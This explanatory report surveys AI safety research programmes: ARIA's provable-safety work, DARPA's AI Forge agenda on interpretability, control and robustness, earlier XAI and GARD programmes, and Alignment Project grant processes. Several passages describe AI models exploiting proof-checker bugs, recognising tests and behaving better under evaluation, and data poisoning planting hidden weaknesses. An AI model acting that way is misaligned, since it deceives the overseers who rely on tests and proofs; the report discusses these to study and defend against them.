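A machine that starts at level 1 has a score of 1/81. Because the score never rises on average, the average score when the machine stops is at most 1/81. A failed machine has a score of 1, so if more than one machine in 81 failed, those machines alone would push the average above 1/81. The chance of failure is therefore at most 1/81, or about 1.2%, and the controller meets the specification.

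The true figure under this model is slightly lower, because machines that shut down safely still have a score of 1/243. If *f* is the chance of failure, then

*f* × 1 + (1 − *f*) × 1/243 = 1/81

which gives *f* = 2/242, or about 0.8%. The certificate overstates the danger a little, which is acceptable in a safety limit.

The checker examined one step from each of four levels, without having to trace the endless ways the level could rise and fall. Avoiding this work matters far more for a power grid, which has too many possible states to list. Finding a suitable *B* for such a system may be very hard, so Ammann proposes neural certificates, where a neural network learns *B* and a simpler program checks it.

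### When the model is wrong

Suppose the danger level actually rises with probability 0.4. The chance of failure from level 1 is then about 7.6%, more than six times the certified limit. The proof is still valid, but it assumes the wrong probability. If the engineers had used the right figure, the checker would have rejected the certificate, because the average score would rise by 40% at each step.

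The most serious criticism of the approach is that the model may not match the world. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects several versions of this criticism. One is that science has no complete model of the physical world linking an agent's actions to their results. Another is that engineers may be unable even to list the features of the environment they need to model. In the example, the engineers might have the right probability for normal days but leave out the days when someone is repairing the machine.

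Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, because a regulator can dispute a stated probability of 0.25 much more easily than an engineer's general confidence. But people may trust a wrong figure more when it comes with a proof. They also argue that if an AI system can plan well enough to endanger humanity, accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is weaker, because an attacker needs to understand only one way of causing harm, while a guarantee has to cover all of them.

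A better reply is to include the uncertainty in the model. Suppose the engineers know only that the chance of a rise is between 0.2 and 0.4, and that it may change from step to step. They could guess how likely each value is, which is the Bayesian approach, or require the proof to hold for every value in the range. Safeguarded AI's mathematicians want their language to allow both approaches, and call uncertainty without assigned probabilities "Knightian".

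For this range, the score (2/3)^(5 − *k*) works. Its average stays constant when the chance of a rise is 0.4 and falls when the chance is lower. It shows that the chance of failure starting from level 1 is at most 16/81, or about 20%, and a sharper version that equals zero at shutdown lowers this limit to 7.6%. The guarantee now covers the real machine, but the machine no longer meets the 2% specification. The engineers would have to improve the controller or measure the probability more precisely. The proof would still be wrong if the true chance were 0.45.

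Dalrymple and colleagues also give a simple formula for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a system with a proof covering *n* steps will meet its specification with probability at least

(1 − *ε*)^*n*

If a system has a 0.1% chance of error at each step, its chance of finishing without an error is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. One remedy is to let the system run for a limited time and verify it again before it continues.

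Safeguarded AI also relies on run-time monitoring, which compares what happens with the model's predictions. In the example, a monitor could raise an alarm if the level rose at least 35 times in 100 steps. It would raise a false alarm less than 2% of the time if the true chance of a rise were 0.25, and would detect the error about 87% of the time if the chance were 0.4. However, when the chance is 0.4, a run starting at level 1 lasts only about three steps on average, so collecting 100 steps would take about 32 runs, with a 92% chance that at least one would end in failure. This kind of monitoring works best when engineers can gather plenty of data before a failure would matter.

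A backup controller can help sooner. Suppose one takes over permanently when the level reaches 3 and keeps the chance of a rise down to 0.1. The overall chance of failure falls from 7.6% to about 0.3%, even though the main controller's model is still wrong. This is why the backup was so important in the original design. The engineers then depend on their model of the backup, which should be easier to get right because the backup can be much simpler.

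### The difficulty of specifying harm

The example simply declared that level 5 was failure, but real specifications have to define harm in mathematical terms. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A rule against advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to find out what it believes, and none exists yet.

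A safety proof can be valid even if its specification does not capture the harm to be prevented. Engineers often specify something measurable in place of harm, such as a temperature reading, and a controller could then meet the specification by cooling only the thermometer.

A team can make progress by choosing narrower problems. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in permitted places. Specifying the behaviour of a whole system also helps. A team can state that a self-driving car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can define mathematically what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. AI systems could help too, by finding cases where two proposed specifications conflict and asking people which is right.

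These replies are convincing for a machine with a limited job, but much less so for a general assistant like Alice's, which books restaurants, answers medical questions and writes emails. Dalrymple and colleagues say that other approaches to AI safety also need a precise statement of what people want. That is mostly true, but a method that learns from human feedback can use an imprecise statement, whereas a proof needs an exact one from the start.

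Verification may also have a limit that better specifications would not remove. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any fixed set of proof rules contains limited information, so it cannot settle every question about systems that contain far more. More computing power would not help. This rules out a universal verifier, but it matters less to engineers, who can choose to build a system that has a manageable proof.

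### Ordinary software and the cost of proof

Proving that even ordinary software is correct has taken a great deal of labour. According to ARIA, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. CompCert, a verified program that translates code into machine instructions, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. DARPA's HACMS programme showed that verified software could withstand expert attackers, but few companies could afford to build all their products this way.

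ARIA is betting that AI will greatly reduce the cost. It cites a 2025 benchmark by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, in which AI models had to write programs to meet 12,504 formal specifications and prove them correct. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, 44% of those in Verus, a tool for the Rust language, and 27% of those in Lean, which mathematicians also use. These rates are probably out of date, as models have since improved. But the benchmark supplied the specifications, and Ammann expects people to be needed most for that part of the work.

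Nobody has to trust the AI model that writes a proof, because a small checking program accepts only valid proofs. The model can therefore use any search method. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for such a checker. Separate checking is the strongest reply to the criticism about cost, because it lets a team use a fast, unreliable system without giving up the guarantee.

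Relying on a proof checker also makes it a target. An AI model tasked with producing proofs may find a bug in the checker that lets a false one through, just as models in training learn to exploit mistakes in their rewards. ARIA expects this and wants teams to verify the proof software too. Even a correct program can be compiled into faulty machine code, and attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware. Proofs can cover machine code and hardware, but manufacturers often describe how a chip behaves only in hundreds of pages of prose, so someone has to write a mathematical description first.

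ARIA expects each cybersecurity team, typically two to four people, to spend up to £200,000 on computing in an average eight-week cycle.

It is too early to judge these teams by results. The first were due to start on 1 September 2026, so their first cycle would end in late October. In each cycle, a team spends six weeks building and verifying its software, and an independent group of attackers then spends a week trying to break it. The attack is necessary because a proof does not cover threats that its specification leaves out.

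*Containment Verification* (2026) illustrates what a proof about ordinary software can do for AI safety. It concerns the software that sits around an AI model and decides whether to carry out each action the model requests. A proof that this software enforces its rules holds for any request, even if the model is not aligned. The rules can only use information available to the software, such as the type of action and its details. They could stop an AI agent from deleting files outside its own folder, but not from writing a misleading report inside it.

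The paper also acknowledges that the proof applies to a mathematical description of the software, which could differ from the Python program that runs. A proof can succeed without establishing anything useful. For example, "every payment over £1,000 has a manager's approval" is true of any model that contains no payments. The paper describes how such an empty proof could pass all its checks and leave the running system unmonitored, and it calls for a further test to catch this. For important uses, it recommends combining the proof with sandboxing and other restrictions on what the agent can reach.

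### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network is harder to verify than the software around it. It is a mathematical function, so a proof about it is possible in principle, but it may have billions of adjustable numbers with no obvious meaning. Researchers can already prove some facts about the inputs and outputs of certain networks, for instance that small changes to an image will not change the label a network gives it. Dalrymple points out in the original plan that such a proof can establish adversarial robustness but not physical safety, which also depends on the output's effects on the world.

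Several of ARIA's theory projects address parts of this problem. Stefano Gogioso's team at the company Hashberg is working on faster calculations for verifying neural networks. Alessandro Abate's team at Oxford is studying how to certify AI agents that act in the world. Mirco Giacobbe's team at Birmingham works on supermartingale certificates, the family that includes *B* in the example, and wants to use them for specifications about the order and timing of events. *Neural Model Checking* (2024), which Giacobbe co-wrote, uses a neural network as a certificate for computer hardware designs, so its proofs are about the hardware and should not count as proofs that a network is safe.

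*Compositionality of Lyapunov Functions via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (April 2026) is a more recent paper by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead one of the funded theory projects. A Lyapunov function is a certificate that a system will settle down and stay stable, and the paper is about building one for a large system from those of its parts. In assume-guarantee reasoning, an engineer proves that each part behaves well provided its neighbours do, then checks that the neighbours meet that condition. A power company could then replace one neural controller without proving the whole grid stable again. The theory could be used in a proof about a neural controller, but it is a long way from a guarantee for a frontier model.

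The original programme included a direct test of the idea, which ARIA later cancelled. Machine-learning teams were to train a neural controller for a complex system, prove limits on its chance of failure, and show in simulation that it outperformed controllers without such proofs. Ammann still hopes to work on neural controllers for energy, transport and medical devices, but only after the tools have been shown to work on software.

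## Research on interpretability, control and robustness

Nobody can yet prove that a frontier model is safe, so AI Forge pays university teams to look for other evidence of safety. Its June 2026 research agenda sets out five challenges in each of three areas.

| Area | Challenge | What DARPA wants |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Causal interpretability | Find which mechanisms inside a model cause its decisions |
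| Interpretability | Black-box analysis of long-running failures | Trace a failure to an earlier cause without seeing inside the model |
| Interpretability | Automated interpretability | Generate explanations for different users, and check that they are true |
| Interpretability | Interpretability of agents | Show how an agent set goals, planned, used tools and updated its memory |
| Interpretability | Evaluation of AI for science | Check research results when the AI system knows more than the experts |
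| Control | Verifiable steerability | Build models that recognise when they are unsure, and ask |
| Control | Provenance | Keep a checkable record of what a system is made of |
| Control | Secure sandboxing | Keep an agent's actions, permissions and information flows within set limits |
| Control | Run-time intervention | Correct or pause an agent quickly when it departs from its operator's intent |
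| Control | Predictive evaluation | Design tests that forecast how an agent will perform in use |
| Robustness | Compromised training data | Limit the effect of malicious data that nobody has found |
| Robustness | Adaptive adversaries | Build defences that adjust as attackers learn |
| Robustness | Groups of agents | Keep a group working when an adversary has subverted some members |
| Robustness | Continual learning | Let a system learn during use without letting an adversary corrupt it |
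| Robustness | Credible benchmarks | Measure robustness well enough for officials to certify a system |

DARPA gives each challenge a question to answer but no numerical target. The examples below use invented figures to show what a test might look like.

### Which mechanism caused a decision

According to DARPA, many current interpretability methods find only correlations between a model's internal signals and its outputs. Suppose a model classifies aerial photographs of vehicles as military or civilian, and an engineer finds an internal signal that is high in nine out of ten photographs the model labels "military". The signal may cause the label, or it may respond to something that often appears in the same photographs, such as snow.

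To find a cause, the engineer has to intervene. She runs the model on a photograph it labels "military", replaces the signal with the value it had for a civilian vehicle, and sees whether the label changes. Replacing any signal might disturb the model, so she also needs a control test in which she replaces an unrelated signal. A simple measure is

effect = share of labels that change − share that change in the control test

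Suppose she uses 200 photographs. Replacing signal A changes 12 labels, replacing signal B changes 150, and replacing the unrelated signal changes 10. The effect of A is (12 − 10)/200, or 1%, which could easily be chance. The effect of B is 70%, so B is part of the cause even if A matched the labels more closely.

It is harder to show that a signal plays no part. If two mechanisms can each produce the label alone, switching off only one changes nothing, so the engineer has to switch off both to see that they matter. A model with a thousand mechanisms has almost half a million pairs to try. Replacing a signal may also create a combination of signals that never occurs in normal use, and the result is then weak evidence of how the model usually works.

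Academic researchers have shown that causal methods can work on a small scale. DARPA wants methods that also predict how a mechanism will behave under stress and detect when a model's internal logic shifts during operation. A good test would be to have an engineer use a signal she has found inside an image model to predict which photographs from a new region the model will mislabel. Her method is useful if its predictions are more accurate than a simpler forecast based on the model's past mistakes.

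DARPA also hopes to use causal methods to extract new concepts from models trained on scientific data, which would benefit science but would not make the models safer.

The agenda includes black-box analysis because government users may not be able to see inside a company's model. Suppose an agent that manages spare parts orders the wrong engine on day 30, and investigators suspect a note it saved on day 3. They can replay the record with and without the note, repeating each version many times because the agent may act differently each time. If it makes the mistake in 16 of 20 replays with the note and in 2 of 20 without it, the note is probably a cause. This method requires a full record, so DARPA also wants tools that monitor agents continuously and store verifiable logs.

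### Models that ask when they are unsure

In *Frontier AI for National Security*, Marge (2026), who manages AI Forge at DARPA, writes that commercial AI agents are becoming more autonomous while safety filters fail under stress. Marge wants mechanisms inside the model that reliably hand control back to a person, and suggests building them with methods including further training, direct changes to the model's internal representations, and built-in estimates of uncertainty.

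The decision to ask can follow a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability that an action is right, *C* the cost of a wrong action and *c* the cost of asking. The model should ask when

(1 − *p*) × *C* > *c*

If a mistake wastes 200 minutes and asking a question takes one, the model should ask unless its confidence is at least 99.5%. This rule works only if that confidence is accurate. A model that reports 99.8% confidence but is right 97% of the time will act without asking, and its mistakes will waste an average of six minutes per action.

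A model with a misgeneralised goal can have accurate confidence about facts and still be wrong about what its user intends. The assistant that learned to book restaurants for Alice might correctly estimate a 99% chance of getting a table when it was unclear whether she wanted one. DARPA recognises this problem and wants models to defer when their goals or constraints change, as well as when a task is difficult. But uncertainty about intent is harder to test, because researchers need to know what the user would have said if the model had asked.

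Applicants have to supply tests that show whether a model follows its operator's intent, and a fair test would count the unnecessary questions the model asks as well as the mistakes it misses. Suppose a model makes 10,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and checks with its operators on 90 of the wrong ones and about 5% of the correct ones. The operators receive about 585 questions, and only 90 of them (15%) prevent a mistake. People who answer that many needless questions may soon approve everything without reading it.

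The approach also conflicts with another of DARPA's aims. According to the agenda, national security systems must act faster than traditional human oversight allows, and pausing for human input slows them down. DARPA wants models to pause when the stakes are high, but in combat people may not have time to respond at those moments.

### A record of what a system is made of

A government agency that buys an AI agent may get a foundation model from one company, tools from several others and frequent updates to all of them. Other AI agents may have written some of the code or training data. One flawed batch of AI-generated data could spoil a later round of training, and engineers might struggle to find the cause without a record of where the data came from.

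Ordinary software already provides part of the solution. A program can compute a short fingerprint of a file, and changing even one character produces a different fingerprint. The developer signs the fingerprint cryptographically, and the buyer recomputes it to confirm that the file hasn't changed since it was signed. This shows who issued the file, but not whether it is safe to use.

DARPA wants to extend the record to every stage from training to deployment, including the work of AI agents. It lists four questions officials ask before they deploy a system: what exactly is running, which parts were written by people and which by AI, what has changed since the last version, and how the update has changed the risk. Officials could use signatures and logs to answer the first three. For the fourth, DARPA suggests behavioural "diff testing", in which engineers give the old and new versions the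 same tasks and compare the results.

The result of such a comparison is only statistical. If 1,000 test tasks show no change, engineers can be 95% confident that the update affects no more than about 0.3% of similar tasks. A system that handles a million tasks a day could still behave differently on about 3,000 of them. If the tests leave out an important kind of task, the result does not apply to it.

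Training data is the biggest gap. The agenda's robustness section acknowledges that nobody can realistically guarantee the integrity of data gathered from the internet, and that a very small number of manipulated files can plant a hidden weakness. Even a perfect record of the files a developer used would not show which were malicious. Buyers could check the record by repeating the training, but few could afford to for a frontier model, so they would probably have to trust much of what the developer tells them about training.

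### Tests that forecast behaviour

The Federation of American Scientists says in a policy proposal, *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, that the Pentagon lacks standardised AI safety benchmarks, especially for open-ended tasks. The Pentagon does have methods for organising evidence about a system, including one that Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) present on behalf of its AI office in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. But an assurance case built with such methods still depends on the quality of the test results used as evidence.

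DARPA considers today's benchmarks poor predictors of real performance. They measure an agent's behaviour on a fixed set of tasks, whereas real operations are messier. A capable agent may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Suppose an agent breaks its rules in 10% of real tasks but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will see it break the rules in only 2% of tests, and they can't correct the figure unless they know how many tests it recognised.

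DARPA wants evaluators to disrupt an agent's environment and observe how it copes. This is particularly helpful for rare failures. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous mistake only if its radio link drops during a handover, which happens in one mission in 1,000. Testers force the link to drop in 1,000 simulated missions, and the agent makes the mistake in 50 of them. The estimated risk per real mission is

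50/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/20,000

Ordinary testing would need about 20,000 missions, on average, to reveal one such mistake. The shortcut works only if the testers think of the radio link and know how often it drops, so they could easily miss a danger that nobody had imagined.

The agenda also calls for realistic scenarios that respond to the agent's actions, teams of testers who look for deception and drifting goals, and benchmarks that change often enough that agents won't have seen them before. These methods don't guarantee a good forecast. DARPA wants evidence that test results "credibly predict" performance, so someone has to record a forecast before deployment and compare it with what happens. For example, a laboratory might forecast 5 failures per 1,000 tasks for one agent and 20 for another. If the actual rates are 18 and 22, the tests ranked the agents correctly but badly understated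 the first agent's risk.

### The second edition

By autumn 2026, the programme's website listed a second edition of the agenda, with nine challenges in four areas. The table below gives their likely origins in the June edition, inferred from the titles that GovSignals lists.

| Area | Challenge in the second edition | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Predict emerging failure | Causal interpretability; black-box analysis |
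| Interpretability | Establish causal accountability | Causal interpretability; black-box analysis; interpretability of agents |
| Control | Enforce authorised bounds | Secure sandboxing; perhaps run-time intervention |
| Control | Verify steerability as objectives and conditions change | Verifiable steerability |
| Control | Control autonomous R&D and experimentation | Mostly new |
| Robustness | Preserve mission integrity against adaptive adversaries | Adaptive adversaries; perhaps groups of agents |
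| Robustness | Sustain secure and available AI through compromise and disruption | Compromised training data; perhaps continual learning |
| Assurance | Verify scientific outputs that exceed human expertise | Evaluation of AI for science |
| Assurance | Maintain defensible mission assurance over time | Predictive evaluation; perhaps provenance and credible benchmarks |

The steerability challenge is almost unchanged, and the evaluation of AI for science moved from interpretability to assurance. Automated explanation, provenance, continual learning and groups of agents no longer have challenges of their own. DARPA may have dropped them or included them in broader challenges. Losing provenance would be a mistake, because an agency can hardly maintain assurance through a series of updates without knowing what each one changed.

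The clearest addition is the control of autonomous research and development. In June, DARPA had mentioned guarding against a rogue AI scientist only as one use for sandboxing. After an expert workshop in July 2025 on AI systems that help to develop AI, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that some observers expect this work to speed up sharply and become harder for people to understand and control, while others see the systems as ordinary software tools. DARPA can fund the challenge without settling this disagreement, because an agent that runs experiments can do harm even if it never speeds up AI research.

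The new edition also places more emphasis on time. Three of the four questions that introduce its areas are about how to keep control or trust as missions, adversaries or conditions change, and the fourth is about whether operators can detect a failure early enough to act. This emphasis makes sense for systems that companies update every few months, but a 12-month project can observe only a few such changes. The programme's own research probably had little influence on the revision, because the website still listed no active projects in August.

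### Explainable AI, 2017 to 2021

DARPA's earlier Explainable AI programme aimed to help people "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems (quoted in Clancey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*). *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) lists what a user should be able to find out, including why the system chose one action over another, when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct it.

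DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) programme tested AI systems that classified material for intelligence analysts and autonomous systems that used reinforcement learning to carry out simulated missions. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes pilot studies in 2018 and plans for a final library of software tools. Gunning and Aha (2019) report in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* that the teams measured whether explanations improved users' understanding, trust and task performance.

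These measures can move in different directions. Suppose an AI system gives 100 recommendations and 80 are right. A user who accepts them all is right 80 times. She can do better only by spotting wrong recommendations without rejecting too many right ones. If a fluent explanation persuades her to accept everything, her trust rises, but she no longer catches any of the 20 mistakes.

DARPA-funded researchers compared four combinations of explanations and found that none was clearly best, although some had significant strengths. Researchers often measure how well people understand an AI system by asking them to predict what it will do, but Hamid, Dodge and colleagues warn that the traditional way of scoring these predictions can be misleading. In a study with 69 participants, they used a different measure, "Loss in Value", to find out whom the explanations helped and when.

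The programme published its retrospective in 2021, but independent studies are a better guide to whether explanations help people make decisions. In AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023), a research group worked with experts on detecting online shopping fraud and matching papers with peer reviewers. The group concluded that popular general-purpose explanation methods did not improve people's performance on the real tasks that had motivated them. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI* calls the evidence that explanations improve users' accuracy inconclusive.

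One reason may be that people don't study the explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants in its experiment often spent little time on them. The paper also describes work by Buçinca and colleagues on designs that force people to think before they accept an AI system's advice, for example by having them make their own decision first. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked them less. A company that measures customer satisfaction might therefore choose the less effective design.

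Better research methods might still reveal benefits. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 papers with user studies and sorted their measures into trust, understanding, usability and the joint performance of people and AI. A method can fail on one of these measures and succeed on another. On balance, Explainable AI produced methods and user studies but did not establish that explanations generally lead to better decisions.

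The problem remains unsolved in 2026. DARPA warns that automated explanations may be fluent but untrue, and says that interpretability methods don't scale to larger models and more varied uses. It has raised its standard of evidence by requiring teams to test their methods on realistic tasks, the kind of test that the general-purpose methods failed.

### GARD and the defence against deception

DARPA's earlier programme on adversarial robustness was Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). DARPA (2019) introduced it with the example of an altered stop sign that a person could still read but a self-driving car's software classified as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Existing defences protected only against attacks that their designers had anticipated.

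The call for proposals, DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, sought theory, algorithms and better methods of evaluation. A theory might explain why AI systems are vulnerable at all, and so lead to defences against whole families of attacks. DARPA's *GARD* lists four public resources from the programme:

- Armory, a testbed that lets researchers repeat the same evaluation of a defence;
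- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library for testing and defending machine-learning models;
- APRICOT, a dataset for studying how well printed patterns deceive object-detection software in the real world;
- a set of sample defences from Google Research, each based on a common idea, which serve as "test dummies".

These are useful because a defence that works only in its inventor's laboratory is of little practical use. But ART began outside GARD, as DARPA (2021) acknowledges. GARD paid to extend and mature the library, so only those improvements should count towards the programme's additionality.

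DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (March 2024) reported that DARPA had handed defensive technology from GARD to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The transfer does not show how many deployed systems became harder to deceive, and DARPA's summary of the programme gives no final scores for the defences. GARD's contribution to testing is therefore much clearer than its contribution to robustness.

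GARD concentrated on small changes to a model's inputs, such as altered images. By 2026, DARPA was listing attacks that exploit generative models, interfere with an agent's use of tools or adapt over many steps. Testing whether a printed pattern fools a camera reveals little about how well an agent that reads emails and runs programs would resist such attacks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites the spread of autonomous agents and growing misuse as reasons for updating its priorities.

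Part of the original problem also remains unsolved. GARD set out to replace simplistic measures of robustness, and AI Forge's June agenda again includes a call for common measures to replace improvised tests. This suggests that a shared testbed may not lead to a lasting standard. The earlier funding may still have been worthwhile, because better tests can show that a promising defence fails before anyone relies on it.

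### Is military reliability the same as public safety?

One objection to counting AI Forge as safety research is that a perfectly reliable weapon can still endanger the public. An AI system that always attacks the target its operator selects meets DARPA's definition of control, even if the operator's choice of target endangers bystanders. Better control protects bystanders only from the system's mistakes.

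Parts of the agenda support the objection. DARPA holds that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh its risks, so it funds ways to secure systems that learn during use and does not ask whether anyone should deploy them. A hospital might reasonably decide not to let a system learn during use until researchers have solved the security problems. DARPA also wants a group of agents to complete its mission even after an adversary has subverted some of them. For many civilian services, it would be safer to shut the whole group down.

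Civilian systems can't always stop safely. An AI system that helps to balance an electricity grid may cause a blackout if it switches itself off, so its operators also need it to keep working under attack. Whether stopping safely or continuing to work takes priority depends more on the task than on whether the customer is military.

The objection is much weaker for the research described in most detail above. A goal can misgeneralise in a military planner or in Alice's assistant, and an agent that recognises tests can mislead a general or a hospital manager. Records of what changed in a software update would be as useful to a bank as to an army. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) argues more broadly that government and business both need confidence that AI tools are reliable and secure, and calls for research that serves both.

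Military use of AI can also put the public at risk. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the programme as a way to get alignment research into government and military use. If armed forces are going to use advanced AI anyway, preventing an unintended attack would make the public much safer. The argument is less persuasive if better assurance leads them to use AI where they would otherwise have kept a person in charge.

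Civilians can benefit from this research only if they can use the results. GARD's public tools are encouraging, and GovSignals says AI Forge projects should release their work under permissive open-source licences. But a method tuned to military tasks may not transfer to civilian ones, even if it is freely available. DARPA could check this by also testing each method on a civilian task. For example, a technique that makes a military planner ask before acting on outdated orders should also make a personal assistant ask before booking a restaurant its user may no longer want.

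## How projects are chosen, paid and stopped

In August 2025, an economist with an idea for rules that would discourage AI agents from misbehaving could apply to the Alignment Project for money. She first had to submit an expression of interest by 10 September, six weeks after the fund opened. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed up to 500 words on the problem and her solution, 500 on what she would deliver and when, and 200 on the budget. She also had to list her team's five most relevant research outputs and name a university, non-profit or company to receive the grant.

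### From 800 applications to 60 grants

Reviewers assessed each expression of interest on five criteria:

- relevance: a well-defined problem that fits the fund's aims;
- feasibility: a realistic method, timetable and budget;
- innovation: more than an incremental improvement on existing work;
- actionability: concrete outputs, and a plan for getting them to people who can use them;
- team: the expertise, track record and resources to deliver.

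Some of these criteria conflict. The most original ideas are often the hardest to plan realistically, and a reviewer with only 1,200 words to read may rely on the team's track record instead. That could count against the newcomers from other fields whom UK AISI wanted to attract, such as our economist, who may have published a lot about contracts between people and nothing about AI.

AISI asks applicants to its smaller Challenge Fund for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". The Alignment Project's guidance has no such condition, either in its five criteria or elsewhere. A proposal for a method that frontier companies were about to develop anyway could therefore have scored well on all five criteria.

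UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101. It had planned to announce the shortlist on 17 September, a week after the deadline. If it kept to that date and most applications arrived just before the deadline, reviewers had to assess about 160 each working day.

Each shortlisted team then had four weeks to write a full proposal with a research sponsor, who helped refine the idea. This help would be especially useful to the economist, because a sponsor who knows the alignment literature could tell her which of her assumptions do not hold for AI systems. UK AISI gave the final assessment to a panel independent of the sponsors, because a sponsor who has helped improve a proposal will probably want it to win. Each organisation in the coalition could also score applications by its own criteria.

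More than 800 teams applied for the first grants, and about seven in eight did not get past the short form. Grants went to 60 projects, which was 59% of the shortlist and at most 7.5% of all applicants.

### What the average grant was worth

UK AISI writes that the first round awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects. The earlier announcements, in February 2026, had left it unclear whether these projects would share the full £27 million. DSIT had called the money "now available" and promised a second round, which suggested that it might keep some back.

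The later account is more convincing because it describes what happened, whereas DSIT was describing a plan. It also fits what OpenAI, the largest known company donor, said at the time. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, its £5.6 million would pay for more of the already vetted projects "in the current round". On the later account, the average grant was about £450,000.

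The £27 million may include the £5 million in cloud computing credits that the technology news site DIGIT reported at the launch. If so, the average cash grant was nearer £370,000.

OpenAI also said that its gift did not influence the selection process. A company would probably say this regardless, but the timing supports it, because experts had already reviewed the proposals. A company that joins before a future round could have more influence if the coalition's funders can still score applications.

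Individual grants can differ greatly from the average. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that four Canadian projects will each receive $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. If these are Canadian dollars, each project gets roughly £90,000 a year. The first year costs $660,000. If the $1 million must also cover extensions, the remaining $340,000 is enough to extend only two of the four projects in full.

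### Payment after the work

UK AISI pays winning teams monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones, though it may make one payment in advance in exceptional circumstances. A £450,000 project that lasts 18 months costs £25,000 a month, so the host needs at least that much in the bank, and more if claims take a while to process. A large university could easily cover this, but a new non-profit might struggle to pay its staff.

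UK AISI promises in *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* to cover 100% of eligible costs, so the host does not have to contribute. But awards are in pounds, so foreign hosts bear the exchange-rate risk. If the pound falls 10% against the dollar, an American team can pay for a tenth less work at home.

UK AISI's *How to apply* describes the institute's funding agreement as standard and non-negotiable, though other coalition members may set different terms. Under the *Example of DSIT AISI Grant Funding Agreement*, officials review each grant every month. Because the institute reviews grants often and pays in arrears, it can notice problems early and withhold money while a team fixes them.

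Milestones work better for engineering than for theory. A team can promise to run an experiment by June, but a mathematician can't promise to prove a theorem by then, because the theorem may be false. A fairer milestone would be to prove or disprove one special case. For example, our economist could promise to find out whether her rules work for two AI agents before she tries them on a thousand.

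At the end, the team submits a final report, and Alignment Project staff check whether it achieved everything it had agreed to. The selection panel had to be independent of the research sponsor, but the guidance does not require the same of this final check. A sponsor who has advised a project from the start is well placed to understand its results, but also likely to judge them leniently.

### ARIA's freedom to stop

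ARIA gives a few people more freedom to change a programme's plans. The programme director and two senior colleagues were able to cancel the largest planned Safeguarded AI grant without a vote by an outside panel.

ARIA accepts applications to the programme's current cybersecurity call at any time and reviews them in quarterly batches. It may decide to fund nobody in a batch, pause the call or close it early.

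Researchers have much less freedom. Under ARIA's terms for grants to individuals, recipients need written approval to change their project's activities, and the agreement can end before the funding period does. A mathematician who finds a better problem halfway through would have to persuade ARIA before switching to it.

Stopping quickly saves money that would have gone to research with little purpose, but it wastes some of the applicants' work. ARIA had offered to fund up to five teams for three and a half months while they prepared full proposals for the grant it then cancelled. The Alignment Project, by contrast, gave its shortlisted teams a sponsor's time but paid only the winners.

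A fast decision also depends heavily on the judgement of whoever makes it. Dalrymple's forecast about AI capabilities has held up well so far, but one good forecast is little evidence that the next director will be right. A panel might have taken several months longer to reach the same decision, or it might have caught a mistake.

### AI Forge's forum

AI Forge works through a forum of universities, frontier companies and government bodies. DARPA made the forum responsible for identifying, funding and managing the research. Its administrator, the non-profit Riverside Research, circulates each call, collects the submissions and signs the contracts.

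The projects are called Project Ventures. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, put their budgets at $750,000 to $3 million "or higher" and their length at up to a year. The first round's cap of $1.5 million was half the $3 million figure, though the cap excluded computing costs.

According to GovSignals, the selection goes as follows:

1. A university submits an abstract of up to five pages on one challenge.
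2. The forum's Governing Council chooses which teams to invite to a Pitch Day.
3. The teams present their proposals, and the council picks the winners.
4. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university.
5. The team works for 12 months and demonstrates its results to the council.

Each university may submit only one abstract per round. If it sends several, only the first that meets the rules is reviewed. This limits the council's workload, but it moves much of the competition inside universities, where administrators may favour a well-known professor over a better idea. The same rule would have removed more than 330 of the Alignment Project's applications before review.

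The head of a project and any co-leaders must also be American citizens or permanent residents. Foreign researchers who aren't permanent residents can take part, even as technical leads, but need approval before the pitch. These limits are understandable in a programme for the armed forces, but they exclude many people who could help with a problem as general as goal misgeneralisation.

DARPA also asked universities whether they had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days of selection. The question makes sense for a one-year project, because four months of contract negotiation can delay the results by a third of the project's length. But it could also favour universities with fast legal departments, regardless of the quality of their research.

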